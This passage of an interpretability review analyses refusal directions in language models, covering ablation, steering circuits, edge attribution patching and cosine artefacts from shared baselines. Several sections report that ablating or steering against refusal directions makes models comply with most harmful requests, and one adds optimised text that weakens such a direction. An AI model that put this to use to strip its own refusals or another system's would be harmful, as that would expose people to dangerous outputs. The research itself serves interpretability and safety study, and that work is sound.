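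In the same model, ablating more independent directions at once reduced refusals further with each one added. With four or more, the combined effect exceeded that of the original direction, but the gains became smaller. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no such improvement. Wollschläger and colleagues took this as evidence that the independent directions capture different aspects of refusal, and concluded that several distinct mechanisms drive it.

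### One mechanism or several?

The evidence for distinct mechanisms is weaker than the evidence for distinct directions, partly because of how the directions were trained. Wollschläger and colleagues trained every direction on the same target answers, which they had generated by steering the model with the original direction. They acknowledge that training each new direction to imitate the original's effect may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

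Two directions can also be representationally independent even if a later component reads both and writes somewhere else, because the definition compares only their expression. A cosine at the last token doesn't measure what happens at other tokens.

A single mechanism can also produce additive effects, so additivity doesn't show that directions act through separate mechanisms. Suppose one late neuron sums four orthogonal coordinates, each equal to 1 on harmful requests, and the model refuses if the sum exceeds a threshold. The threshold is 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5, each for a quarter of the requests. The sum is 4, so the model refuses every harmful request. Each ablation lowers the sum by 1 and the refusal rate by 25 percentage points. The ablations don't change the other coordinates, so the four directions count as independent if the activation's length barely changes, even though every refusal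 depends on the same neuron.

Separate mechanisms can still have non-additive effects. If either of two mechanisms could trigger a refusal on its own, ablating only one would not reduce refusals, but ablating both would stop them.

The effect of ablating the original direction is another reason to suspect a common path. Ablating it should leave the independent directions as strongly expressed as before, yet the model then complies with most harmful requests. If those directions belonged to mechanisms that could produce refusals by themselves, the model would have kept refusing.

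Treating the judge's scores as shares of requests gives a rough estimate of the overlap. Gemma 2 2B initially refused about 97.5% of requests. Ablating the original direction switched at least 76% from refusal to compliance, and ablating the first independent direction switched about 33%. These shares add up to more than 97.5%, so at least 12% of requests must have switched under either ablation. The model refused those requests only when both signals were present, so the signals must combine somewhere. They may combine only in the final sum that determines the next token, so most of the earlier computation could still be separate.

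A better test would check whether one direction changes the effect of the other. *Parasite Features* (2026) proposes that if two directions operate independently, moving along one should not shift the decision boundary that the other sets. The neuron with four inputs fails this test, because removing one coordinate means another must be larger to cause a refusal. For the refusal directions, one could ablate the original and measure whether the model now needs more steering along an independent direction to refuse.

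*Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) instead tests whether the order of interventions matters. It steers with one direction related to moral reasoning at layer 5 and another at layer 10, then swaps them. The order made an average difference of 0.719, compared with 0.915 for random pairs of directions, and the paper interprets this as evidence of independent pathways. But about eight of the 100 random pairs depended even less on the order, so the reported p-value below 0.0001 seems far too low. A pair of directions that hardly affect the model would also pass this test.

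Selective effects would be more informative than additive ones. For instance, in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), two directions 75 degrees apart each mainly control a different category of refusal.

It also matters whether the model ordinarily uses the independent directions. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that adding text to a harmful request can weaken the first of them, so inputs can affect it. But they optimised the text for this purpose, so the experiment doesn't show that the direction varies with ordinary requests, or that the model relies on it to decide which requests to refuse.

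### Angles depend on the choice of coordinates

Even whether two directions are orthogonal depends on how we choose to measure angles, because a model's behaviour doesn't determine the angle between them. The invertible transformations in Venkatesh and Kurapath's second argument leave a network's output unchanged but can change the angles between its activations. For example, a matrix that sends (1, 0) to itself and (0, 1) to (1, 1) puts these two orthogonal directions 45 degrees apart in a model that behaves identically.

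How much this matters depends on the definition of a linear representation. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. Angles are meaningful if only rotated versions of a representation count as the same, but not if any invertible transformation is allowed.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, propose to let the concepts decide. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other. A word's language and the sex of the person it refers to are an example, since both English and French have words for "king" and "queen". Their causal inner product is one in which the directions for causally separable concepts are always orthogonal. Any inner product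 can be written as

$$\langle u, v \rangle_M = u^\top M v$$

for a suitable matrix $M$, and the ordinary dot product is the case where $M$ is the identity. If $M$ instead has ones on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) have an inner product of 0.5. A pair of refusal directions could likewise be orthogonal under the ordinary product but not under the causal one.

Researchers who use the causal inner product still need interventions. They have to assume that some concepts are separable before they can choose $M$, so the method can't show on its own whether refusal and another behaviour are separate. Park and colleagues also derive the inner product from the model's final step, whereas refusal directions usually come from middle layers, with many nonlinear layers after them.

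The evidence for the theory has also drawn criticism. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, an online critique, reports that the orthogonality Park and colleagues observed appears almost everywhere, including where, under the theory, it should not. Wollschläger and colleagues cite the theory as a reason not to infer causal independence from ordinary orthogonality. They add that in Park and colleagues' experiments, independent directions tend to be nearly orthogonal under the ordinary inner product.

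### A theorem in favour of orthogonality

There is also a case for orthogonality. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) prove an upper limit on the unintended effects of an intervention, and the limit falls as features become closer to orthogonal. They assume that the activation is exactly a sum of $n$ unit vectors, $h = z_1 d_1 + \dots + z_n d_n$, and that the model reads the strength of each feature by taking a dot product with the same vector:

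$$d_k \cdot h = z_k + \sum_{i \neq k} z_i\,(d_k \cdot d_i)$$

The sum on the right is interference from other features. If a researcher raises the strength of feature $j$ by $\delta$, the reading of feature $k$ changes by $\delta\,(d_k \cdot d_j)$. This change is 1 when the cosine is 0.2 and $\delta = 5$, and zero when the features are orthogonal.

The theorem compares the output probabilities after the real intervention with those after a perfectly isolated one, where every other reading stays correct. Averaged over all features, the expected squared difference satisfies

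$$\text{mismatch} \;\le\; C\,\big(E_0 + \delta^2 (n-1)\,\mu\big)$$

where $\mu$ is the mean squared cosine between different features, $E_0$ is the interference already present before the intervention, and $C$ reflects how strongly the output responds to the readings.

The theorem doesn't conflict with the refusal experiment, because the theorem assumes that the readings determine the output directly, with no nonlinear layers in between. The orthogonal refusal directions affected each other in those layers. An intervention that is isolated in the theorem's sense may still have side effects. If one feature for estimated danger causes both refusals and warnings, raising only that feature should change both behaviours, and the mismatch can still be zero.

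The guarantee is also weak for realistic dictionaries. Miller and colleagues use an SAE with 65,536 features for activations with 2,304 dimensions. With more features than dimensions, some overlap is unavoidable, and a result known as the Welch bound implies that

$$(n-1)\,\mu \;\ge\; \frac{65{,}536}{2{,}304} - 1 \approx 27$$

The squared difference between two lists of probabilities is at most 2, so even if we ignore $E_0$, the theorem's upper limit on interference is informative only if $C\delta^2$ is below about 0.07. Many small overlaps can add up to a lot of interference, though the actual amount may be far below the limit.

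Miller and colleagues got a more encouraging result. They trained an SAE with a penalty on overlapping features, inserted it halfway through Gemma 2 2B, and fine-tuned the model around it. Then, in maths problems, they replaced the feature for one man's name with the feature for another. The new name appeared in 74.9% of answers with the strongest penalty and 62.2% without one, and maths accuracy stayed about the same.

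More direct measures of interference improved only slightly. For example, the share of the original answer that remained after the swap rose from 76.3% to 77.3%, and weaker penalties reduced it. This is also an easy case for an isolated change, because the name in a maths problem doesn't affect the solution. The researchers retrained the model to work with the new features, so the result is better evidence about how to build a model with separable features than about orthogonal directions in an ordinary one.

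### Personality vectors made orthogonal

Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, built steering vectors for the Big Five personality traits in two ordinary models, Llama-3-8B and an 8B Mistral model, by contrasting text that expresses a high level of a trait with text that expresses a low level. The vectors overlapped considerably, so the researchers made them orthogonal, with all cosines below $10^{-8}$, and compared the effects of steering before and after.

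GPT-4o-mini scored the answers on each trait from 1 to 5. Each number in the table is Llama-3-8B's average score under positive steering minus its average under negative steering, so it must lie between −4 and 4.

| Steered trait | Own effect, original vector | Largest cross-effect, original vector | Own effect, orthogonal vector | Largest cross-effect, orthogonal vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | −3.5 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | −3.0 (neuroticism) |
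| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | −2.9 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | 2.6 (agreeableness) |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | −3.1 (neuroticism) | 3.0 | −2.5 (neuroticism) |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | 2.8 (conscientiousness) | 3.7 | −3.1 (neuroticism) |
| Neuroticism | 3.1 | −3.1 (agreeableness) | 3.2 | −3.1 (agreeableness) |

The average size of the largest cross-effect fell only from 3.1 to 2.9 in Llama and from 2.6 to 2.2 in Mistral. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that removing the geometric overlap doesn't make the traits independent.

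One objection is that their method makes the new vectors orthogonal to each other but not to the old ones. It adjusts all vectors symmetrically, so two vectors 60 degrees apart each turn by 15 degrees. The new openness vector is then 75 degrees from the old neuroticism vector, and the cosine between them is still 0.26, down from 0.5. If the old vector is closer to the direction the model uses, some interference should remain even if later layers add none.

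Results from another of their methods largely answer this objection. The method takes the vectors in order and removes from each its overlap with those before it, so the last vector is orthogonal to the other four original vectors. Whichever trait came last, steering it still shifted some other trait by at least 1.9 points in Llama and 1.5 in Mistral.

It remains unclear whether the vectors were still orthogonal when they were applied to the model. The study builds on a procedure from *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2025), which projects each vector onto a low-dimensional subspace before steering. Five vectors can stay orthogonal after such a projection only if the subspace has at least five dimensions.

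The cross-effects also don't prove that the traits share a mechanism. One judge scored all five traits, and a hostile answer will probably get a low score for agreeableness and a high one for neuroticism, whatever produced it. Answers were less fluent with the orthogonal vectors than in the earlier study, which may have affected the trait scores too. In Mistral, the label "neuroticism" hardly fits the orthogonal vector for that trait, because steering with it shifted extraversion by 1.1 points and left neuroticism almost unchanged.

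How much trait vectors overlap depends on the method used to find them. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) uses regression to find a direction that predicts the score for each trait, and reports little overlap between traits. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) trains each new vector on activations that the previous vectors have already shifted, without adjusting the angles between vectors. When the vectors were trained without these shifts, the model was much less likely to show several requested traits at once. This suggests that vectors interfere less if their training accounts for how the model responds to the others.

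## Dissimilar refusal vectors that use the same circuit

Orthogonal vectors can interfere because later layers process them together, but comparing the model's answers doesn't show which components are responsible. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha traced those components for refusal, using vectors made for the same layer by three methods. The vectors are 65 to 84 degrees apart (cosines of 0.10 to 0.42), but they all act through nearly the same circuit.

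Cheng and colleagues compared three refusal vectors in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The first is the difference-in-means vector. They trained the second to make the desired responses more probable, and the third to make the desired responses more probable than the undesired ones. Adding any of the three makes the model refuse, and subtracting it makes the model comply. In Qwen 3 8B, they used only the difference-in-means vector.

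### Edge attribution patching

A circuit is a set of edges, each running from the output of one component to the input of a later one. The components are attention heads, MLP blocks and the final step that turns activations into next-token scores. An attention head has three separate inputs, called queries, keys and values. Only edges from the steering layer onwards matter, because steering doesn't affect earlier layers. Gemma 2 2B has 8,790 such edges.

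Edge attribution patching estimates how much each edge contributes to the steering effect. Cheng and colleagues adapted it to whole responses as follows:

1. They generate a response with steering and one without, and keep the prompts on which steering switched the model between refusing and complying.
2. They run the model twice on the same prompt and the same response, once with the vector and once without. The text is identical in both runs, so only the activations differ.
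3. At each position in the response, they note which next token each run prefers. Let $m$ be the score (logit) of the steered run's token minus that of the unsteered run's token. They skip positions where both runs prefer the same token.
4. For an edge from $u$ to $v$, they ask how much $m$ would rise in the unsteered run if $v$ received the steered output of $u$ and everything else stayed the same.

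Answering the last question exactly would take a separate run for every edge, so they approximate it with gradients:

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (u_{\text{steered}} - u_{\text{unsteered}}) \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\bigg|_{\,h + \frac{i}{T}\alpha s}$$

Here $s$ is the steering vector and $T = 10$. The gradient $\partial m/\partial v$ measures how strongly $m$ responds to each coordinate of the input to $v$, and the sum averages it over ten steering strengths. The averaging matters when a component responds only to strong steering. Suppose steering changes the output of $u$ by (2, 0), and the gradient of $m$ with respect to the first coordinate is 0 for the first half of the path and 3 for the second half. The average gradient is 1.5, so the edge's score is 2 × 1.5 = 3, whereas using only the gradient at the unsteered activation would give zero.

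They average the scores over all positions and responses and take the highest-scoring edges. They then remove any edge that isn't on a path from the steering layer to the output, and add more edges until the circuit reaches the required size.

### Faithfulness

To check a circuit $C$, Cheng and colleagues steer the model but hold every edge outside $C$ at its unsteered value. Faithfulness is the share of the steering effect that remains:

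$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(M)$ is the value of $m$ when the whole model is steered, and $m(\varnothing)$ is its value without steering. If $m$ is −4 without steering, 6 with the whole model steered and 4.5 with only the circuit steered, faithfulness is 8.5/10, or 85%, which is the paper's threshold for calling a circuit faithful.

In Gemma 2 2B, 900 of the 8,790 edges were enough to reach it. Llama 3.2 3B needed 11% of its edges and Qwen 3 8B needed 8%. The edges outside a circuit had near-zero faithfulness on their own.

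These numbers have two weaknesses. Cheng and colleagues found the circuits using prompts from the same test sets they used to measure faithfulness, so the circuits may fit those prompts too closely. And because the model is given a fixed response, high faithfulness doesn't prove that the circuit would produce a refusal when the model generates its own response.

*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu, 2026), a later study, removes most of the doubt on both points. It found a circuit for refusal steering in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one set of prompts and tested it on another. With 4% of the available edges, the circuit had a faithfulness of 87%. When the model wrote freely, steering against refusal lowered the refusal rate on harmful prompts from 98% to 3%, or to 9% when the steering effect could pass only through the circuit.

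### Overlap and interchangeability

Cheng and colleagues define the overlap of two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the size of the smaller circuit. Whenever they compared a smaller circuit for one vector with a larger circuit for another, the overlap was about 90% or more.

Overlapping circuits may still do different things, so the researchers also steered with one vector while letting its effect pass only through the circuit they had found for another. Every combination kept most of the faithfulness in both models. Random circuits twice the size had a faithfulness below 10%.

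Two circuits with 900 edges each would share more than 10% of their edges by chance, because some kinds of edge are far more likely than others to enter any circuit. If every edge were equally likely to be included, a random circuit with 900 of the 8,790 edges would contain 10.2% of the edges of any other circuit, so two random circuits of that size would share about 92 edges. The following counts combine the number of possible edges of each kind in Gemma 2 2B with the make-up of the difference-in-means circuit.

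| Where the edge leads | Possible edges | Edges in the circuit | Share included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention queries | 4,048 | 82 | 2% |
| Attention keys | 2,024 | 5 | 0.3% |
| Attention values | 2,024 | 329 | 16% |
| MLP blocks | 594 | 392 | 66% |
| Final output | 100 | 92 | 92% |

The circuit contains nearly every edge into the final output and two thirds of those into MLP blocks. Two circuits with this make-up would share many edges even if the choice within each kind were random. If the circuits have $a_k$ and $b_k$ edges of kind $k$, out of $N_k$ possible ones, they share on average

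$$\sum_k \frac{a_k b_k}{N_k}$$

edges. For the difference-in-means circuit and the circuit of the vector trained on desired responses, this gives about 396 of 900 edges, or 44%, if both have 900 edges. In Llama 3.2 3B, the same calculation gives 26%.

Smaller circuits raise the estimate further, because the highest-scoring edges lead mostly to MLP blocks and the output. Of the 100 strongest edges for the difference-in-means vector in Gemma, about 67 would belong to the other vector's circuit by chance. An overlap of 90% is still clearly higher than that, so the vectors have more in common than the kinds of edge they use. But the structure of the model accounts for much of the gap between 10% and 90%.

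The random circuits are a weak comparison for the same reason. About 69% of randomly chosen edges lead to queries and keys, which the refusal vectors' circuits mostly leave out. A random circuit of 1,800 edges would include only about 20 of the 100 edges into the output. Nearly any circuit that carries a steering effect would do better than a random one, whatever behaviour the vector was for.

Even when two vectors use the same edge, they may not send the same signal through it. Gemma has only 11 MLP blocks from layer 15 onwards, and each counts as a single component here. Two vectors could use different neurons in the same block, as Li and Subramani's tasks apparently did.

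### What attention heads copy

An attention head's queries and keys determine its attention scores, which set how much it attends to each earlier token. Its values determine what it copies from those tokens. Cheng and colleagues used the difference-in-means vector to test whether steering changes where heads attend or what they copy.

To freeze the attention scores, they ran the model without steering before each new token and stored the scores. They then ran it with steering, replacing the scores at every layer with the stored ones. Steering could still change what an attention head copied, but not where it attended. They froze the values in the same way. In two further tests, they removed only the vector's direct contribution to the values or to the inputs of the MLP blocks, leaving its indirect effects in place.

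The table shows the share of 100 harmless prompts that each steered model refused, with refusals identified by common refusal phrases. The last column averages the loss of steering effect over harmless and harmful prompts in all three models.

| Change during steering | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 97% | 98% | – |
| Attention scores frozen | 97% | 86% | 93% | 8.8% |
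| Values frozen | 43% | 1% | 51% | 64.0% |
| Direct contribution to values removed | 65% | 11% | 81% | 47.0% |
| Direct contribution to MLP inputs removed | 71% | 47% | 38% | 45.2% |

Steering therefore works mainly through what the heads copy and through the MLP blocks. Part of this result follows from adding the same vector to every token, as Cheng and colleagues did. Let $A_{ij}$ be the share of attention that token $i$ gives to token $j$, and let $W$ be the matrix that turns a token's activation into what the head copies from it. The shares add up to 1, so if we ignore the rescaling step before each head, its output is

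$$\sum_j A_{ij} W (h_j + \alpha s) = \sum_j A_{ij} W h_j + \alpha W s$$

The extra term $\alpha W s$ is the same wherever the head attends. If a head gives 70% of its attention to one token and 30% to another, it copies 0.7 of the term from the first and 0.3 from the second, which add up to the full term.

Uniform steering also has a limited effect on the attention scores. With $B$ as the matrix that compares two tokens, the score between tokens $i$ and $j$ becomes

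$$h_i^\top B h_j + \alpha\, h_i^\top B s + \alpha\, s^\top B h_j + \alpha^2 s^\top B s$$

Attention depends only on differences between scores for the same token $i$. The second and fourth terms don't depend on $j$, so if we ignore how the model encodes token positions, they cancel and only the third can redirect attention. The same algebra applies to other steering vectors, such as one for formality or for writing code. In the experiment, the third term mattered little for refusal.

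The heads copy information that is more specific to the behaviour. Cheng and colleagues compared $Ws$ for individual heads with the vectors that the model uses to score each word in its vocabulary. For one head in layer 16 of Gemma, the closest words for all three vectors were about forbidding things, even though one of them, a trained vector, had no meaningful closest words itself. However, a head in layer 25 gave words related to harm for only two of the three vectors. The researchers picked the words they display by hand from the top 20 for each head, and some of the other words in those lists are unrelated to refusal.

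### Important dimensions

Cheng and colleagues also compared the vectors themselves. They set coordinates of each vector to zero, starting with those to which $m$ responded least. The vectors kept most of their effect with about 85% of their coordinates at zero in Gemma, 96% in Llama and 88% in Qwen. The three vectors' remaining coordinates overlapped significantly more than expected by chance at every level of pruning.

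This overlap isn't independent evidence of a common circuit, because the selection depends on the gradient of $m$ and not on how large the vector is in each coordinate. The gradient reflects which coordinates the later layers respond to in determining whether the model refuses or complies, so two dissimilar vectors could lead to similar selections. Most of the effect also remained when Cheng and colleagues removed a random 40% of the coordinates, which suggests many different subsets work.

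### A refusal circuit or a general route

Cheng and colleagues conclude that steering vectors for refusal converge on functionally similar pathways, regardless of how researchers obtain them. The swapped circuits are good evidence of this for the three vectors they tested, but the result is less surprising because those vectors have a common origin. The researchers used the difference-in-means vector to generate the compliant answers to harmful requests that they needed to train the other two. Those two vectors were therefore trained partly to reproduce its effects.

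A larger gap is that they traced only refusal vectors. The circuit may be specific to refusal, or it may carry almost any steering effect from that layer to the output. The high share of edges into the MLP blocks and the output fits a general circuit, as does the algebra of the values.

Reasoning vectors trained by Sinii and colleagues provide a further hint. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they added a vector just before the last layer and tested which parts of that layer it needed. Adding it only after the attention step kept more than half of the gain in maths accuracy. Inserting it into the values of one head closed the remaining gap, while inserting it into any single query or key had little effect. So a vector for a behaviour unrelated to refusal also worked mainly through values and an MLP block. But a vector added before the last layer has few possible routes, and in Llama-3.1-8B no single head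 accounted for the gap.

Researchers could test whether the shared circuit is specific to refusal by tracing a vector for an unrelated behaviour, such as answering in French, in the same model and at the same layer. They would build the French vector by the same method, add it to the same tokens and choose a strength at which it reliably makes the model answer in French. Then they would steer towards refusal through the French circuit, and towards French through the refusal circuit. If the French circuit preserved 85% of the refusal effect, the shared circuit would be almost no evidence of a mechanism specific to refusal. If it preserved only 20%, while circuits from two different refusal vectors remained interchangeable, the evidence for a refusal circuit would be strong.

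A result in between is more likely, since both circuits would probably include most of the edges into the output. Researchers could then disable only the edges unique to the refusal circuit. If those edges are specific to refusal, steering towards refusal should fail and steering towards French should still work.

Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, show why such a control is useful, though they compared models' answers rather than circuits. They built vectors for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and for utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. In three models, prompting for one framework raised that framework's score and lowered the other's, but both vectors changed the two scores in much the same way. Most of each vector represented a general request to apply some ethical framework.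 A comparison with random vectors could not have shown this, because random vectors don't contain that request.

Xu and Sun's study also shows why the control vector has to be effective. Two vectors that do very little will look interchangeable, and none of the vectors in their main experiment had a large enough effect on new dilemmas to meet the study's standard of usefulness. They partly address this problem with stronger steering and with vectors for optimistic and pessimistic tones, which moved the answers in different directions.

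Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu nearly ran the circuit control. Besides refusal, they traced a vector for sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy. Full steering lowered the average sycophancy score from 80.2 to 38.7 out of 100, and steering through only 4% of the available edges lowered it to 39.4. But they don't report how much the refusal and sycophancy circuits overlap, or what happens when one replaces the other.

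They traced refusal steering from layer 15 and sycophancy steering from layer 20, so a direct comparison of the two circuits would have to leave out the layers in between. But they also built a working sycophancy vector at layer 15, and tracing how it affects the output would give a sycophancy circuit that starts at the same layer as the refusal circuit.

The random circuits can't supply the missing evidence because, by design, they contain none of the edges in the circuit under test. If that circuit includes most of the edges that any steering effect needs, a random circuit has to fail.

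### Steering and ordinary refusals

Even a circuit specific to refusal steering would count as a shared mechanism only if the model also uses it for ordinary refusals. Cheng and colleagues always compare steered with unsteered activations, so their circuits show how steering works, not necessarily how the model ordinarily refuses. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu explicitly distinguish these two questions, and their sycophancy results show how much the difference can matter.

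They made the model sycophantic with instructions instead of steering, and searched for a circuit that accounted for its answers. With only 9,776 edges intact, the sycophancy score fell from 82 to 27. It took almost 100,000 edges to keep the score at 75, compared with about 81 for the full model. The circuit for steering had needed only 2,998 edges. The counts aren't strictly comparable because the larger circuits span the whole model, but steering apparently uses a much smaller circuit than the instructions do.

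For refusal, steering and ordinary behaviour seem to be closer. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu searched for the edges that distinguish a normal run on harmful prompts from one with the refusal direction ablated. A circuit of 10,699 edges, spanning layers before and after the direction, preserved a refusal rate of 91%, compared with 98% in the full model and 31% after ablation. But the part of this circuit after layer 15 isn't the circuit that carries steering, and they don't report how many edges the two share.

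### Independent directions and a common circuit

Wollschläger and colleagues concluded that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal, while Cheng and colleagues found one circuit for three different vectors. Both studies include Gemma 2 2B. The findings are compatible because the two studies measure independence at different places.

Representational independence is only about whether intervening on one direction changes how strongly the other is expressed, and Wollschläger and colleagues didn't test it in the last layers. Circuit overlap counts the connections that carry an effect through to the output, so it can reveal components that two directions share even when neither affects the other's expression.

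In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) measured overlap both in the steering vectors and in the model's activations. They steered four models towards or away from risky choices in a card game and a balloon game. Some vectors came from instructions about the games, and others from the model's own choices. Removing either group's directions from the other group's vectors before steering left 92% of the effect on average. Removing the same directions from the model's activations at every layer left only 61% of the effect of the instruction vectors and 40% of the effect of the choice vectors.

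The vectors had little in common when they entered the model, but their effects later depended on some of the same directions. The 61% estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 34% to 87%. Kocielnik and colleagues also warn that removing directions can disrupt the model's general ability to produce an answer. When they removed a different set of directions, related to wording and quantities, the model's questionnaire answers changed even without steering.

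Refusal may work the same way, with the same later components turning several separate signals into a refusal.

Researchers could test this directly by tracing the circuits of the independent directions in Gemma 2 2B and swapping them. If the circuits are interchangeable, and a French circuit can't replace them, the mechanisms are separate only in the earlier stages. If each direction needs its own circuit, the three vectors probably agree because they have a common origin. Researchers would have to repeat the swap at the level of neurons, because two directions that use the same 11 MLP blocks could still depend on different neurons in each block.

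## Similarity created by shared prompts and baselines

The refusal vectors that Cheng and colleagues traced looked dissimilar but acted through much the same circuit. Conversely, two difference-in-means directions can have a high cosine similarity even though the behaviours have nothing in common inside the model. This can happen because researchers often reuse prompts, speakers or wording from one direction to the next, and anything they reuse can end up in both.

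### Noise from a shared baseline

Suppose a researcher computes a direction for refusing and another for flattering, and subtracts the average of the same baseline prompts from both. Each average comes from a limited sample, so it misses the true average by a random error. Let $t_A$ and $t_B$ be the true differences from the baseline, and $e_A$, $e_B$ and $e_0$ the errors in the three averages. Before scaling to length 1, the two directions are

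$$v_A = t_A + e_A - e_0 \qquad\qquad v_B = t_B + e_B - e_0$$

The baseline's error $e_0$ appears in both. Assume that the true differences are orthogonal, each with squared length $T$, and that the errors are independent, each with an average squared length of $N$. In the dot product of $v_A$ and $v_B$, every term then averages to zero except $e_0 \cdot e_0$, which averages $N$. Each vector has an expected squared length of $T + 2N$, so

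$$\cos(v_A, v_B) \approx \frac{N}{T + 2N}, \qquad N = \frac{d\sigma^2}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of prompts in each average, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of each coordinate across prompts. Averaging reduces the variance of each coordinate to $\sigma^2/n$, and $N$ is the sum of these variances over all $d$ coordinates. The table uses $d = 4096$, $\sigma = 1$ and $T = 100$.

| Prompts per average | $N$ | Expected cosine, same baseline | Expected cosine, separate baselines |
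|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 410 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 128 | 32 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1,024 | 4 | 0.04 | 0 |

In 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of 0.20 is more than 12 standard deviations above the average for random vectors, so that comparison would make two unrelated behaviours look clearly linked. If neither behaviour has any true effect on the activations, the expected cosine is 0.5. Real activations vary more along some directions than others, but the formula still holds if $d\sigma^2$ is their total variance.

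The problem is worst for small samples. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* compares a direction for harmful requests with one for questions about the model's own hidden instructions. Both use the same ten factual questions as their baseline, and their cosine in Gemma 2 9B is 0.25. The study found them with a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two sets of points by the widest possible gap. The direction across that gap is also a difference between two weighted averages, so errors in the baseline affect both directions. According to the formula, unrelated directions would have a cosine of 0.25 if $N$ were about half of $T$, which could easily happen with ten prompts in 3,584 dimensions.

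The study also trained a classifier to separate harmful requests from questions about hidden instructions, without using the factual questions. The classifier sorted held-out prompts perfectly and placed the factual questions about midway between the two sets. This shows that the model represents the two kinds of request differently. But that could be true whether the cosine without shared noise is 0 or 0.25, so the result does not rule out an artefact of the shared baseline, although the study concludes that it does. The smaller Gemma 2 2B gave a similar cosine of 0.28, but with the same prompts, so the same sampling noise may have affected both results.

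A better check would be to recompute one of the directions with ten new factual questions. Shared noise makes directions look more alike, so it doesn't weaken the study's claim that the two directions are distinct. But a claim that the two kinds of refusal have something in common would need this check.

### Components that both prompt sets add

More prompts reduce noise, but they don't remove a difference that all prompts in both sets have from the baseline. For example, both sets may tell the model to play a character while the baseline prompts don't. Let $g$ be the vector this adds to both averages, with squared length $G$, and assume that it is orthogonal to the true differences. If we ignore noise,

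$$\cos(t_A + g,\; t_B + g) = \frac{G}{T + G}$$

With $T = G = 100$, the cosine is 0.5, and using a million prompts instead of a hundred doesn't change it. Separate baselines don't remove this similarity either if both lack the component.

In *A balloon effect*, for example, Kim and Choi (2026) studied how a language model's hidden preferences leak into unrelated text. They told a model in its system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) that it loved something, such as ravens, and then had it continue lists of numbers. To measure the effect inside the model, they ran the same text through it under the raven prompt and under "You are a helpful assistant", then took the difference in average final-layer activations.

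The differences for separate traits had cosines of 0.56 to 0.96. Prompts about loving, hating and just thinking about the same target gave differences with cosines of 0.81 to 0.89. A vector from the loving prompts, if labeled a direction for liking, would therefore represent disliking almost equally well. Kim and Choi estimate that 77% to 95% of the reproducible shift is shared by all their traits, and they interpret the shared part as a general effect of attending to a target.

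The text was the same under both prompts, so differences in the text can't explain the similarity. But the neutral prompt is a single sentence, so every difference measured against it also includes whatever sets that sentence apart from a longer description of a character. Generating more text under the neutral prompt would not help, because the baseline would still be only one prompt.

To isolate one trait, Kim and Choi subtracted the difference for another trait, which cancels the neutral prompt completely:

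$$(h_{\text{raven}} - h_{\text{neutral}}) - (h_{\text{snail}} - h_{\text{neutral}}) = h_{\text{raven}} - h_{\text{snail}}$$

Even the raven–snail contrast mostly reflects which animal the prompt mentions, rather than love for it. In their data, the trait-specific patterns for loving an animal and for often thinking about it correlated at 0.46 to 0.78 when the animal was the same, and slightly negatively when the animals differed. Finding a direction for liking would require a contrast between loving and hating the same animal.

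### Directions from separate speakers

Researchers can also keep the examples behind two directions entirely separate. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* does this for emotions in Moshi, a speech model that listens and talks at the same time. Ten speakers each recorded sentences in a neutral, angry, happy, sad or surprised voice. The researchers ran each recording through Moshi as if the model were speaking, and averaged the activations from the last few frames. Each emotion's direction is its average over 800 recordings minus the neutral average.

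When each emotion's average included all ten speakers, the directions for anger and happiness had a cosine similarity of 0.69 at layer 24. Similarities between different emotions fell by about a third when the directions being compared came from separate halves of the speakers. The study attributes the whole drop to speaker identity.

Part of the drop must have another cause, because each direction now came from five speakers instead of ten and was therefore noisier. To estimate this part, let $r$ be the cosine between two directions for the same emotion from different halves. If the differences between speakers act as independent noise,

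$$r = \frac{T}{T + N} \qquad \text{and, with twice as many speakers,} \qquad \frac{T}{T + N/2} = \frac{2r}{1 + r}$$

$r$ was 0.65 for anger and 0.60 for happiness. With ten speakers, these values would be 0.79 and 0.75. Using five speakers instead of ten would therefore lower the cosines by 18% to 20% even if the directions had never shared any voices. That leaves about half of the reported drop to be explained by the shared voices.

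The same reasoning gives a correction for noise. The expected cosine between independent estimates of two directions is

$$\cos_{\text{observed}} \approx \cos_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{r_A\, r_B}$$

Anger and surprise had a cosine of 0.60 across halves. The reported margins suggest that $r$ for surprise is between 0.61 and 0.65, so the corrected cosine is above 0.9. After this correction for noise, the two emotions are nearly parallel even with the shared voices removed. Happiness was almost as close to surprise (0.59) as to itself (0.60). Only sadness was clearly distinct, with a cosine to itself 0.58 higher than its cosine to any other emotion.

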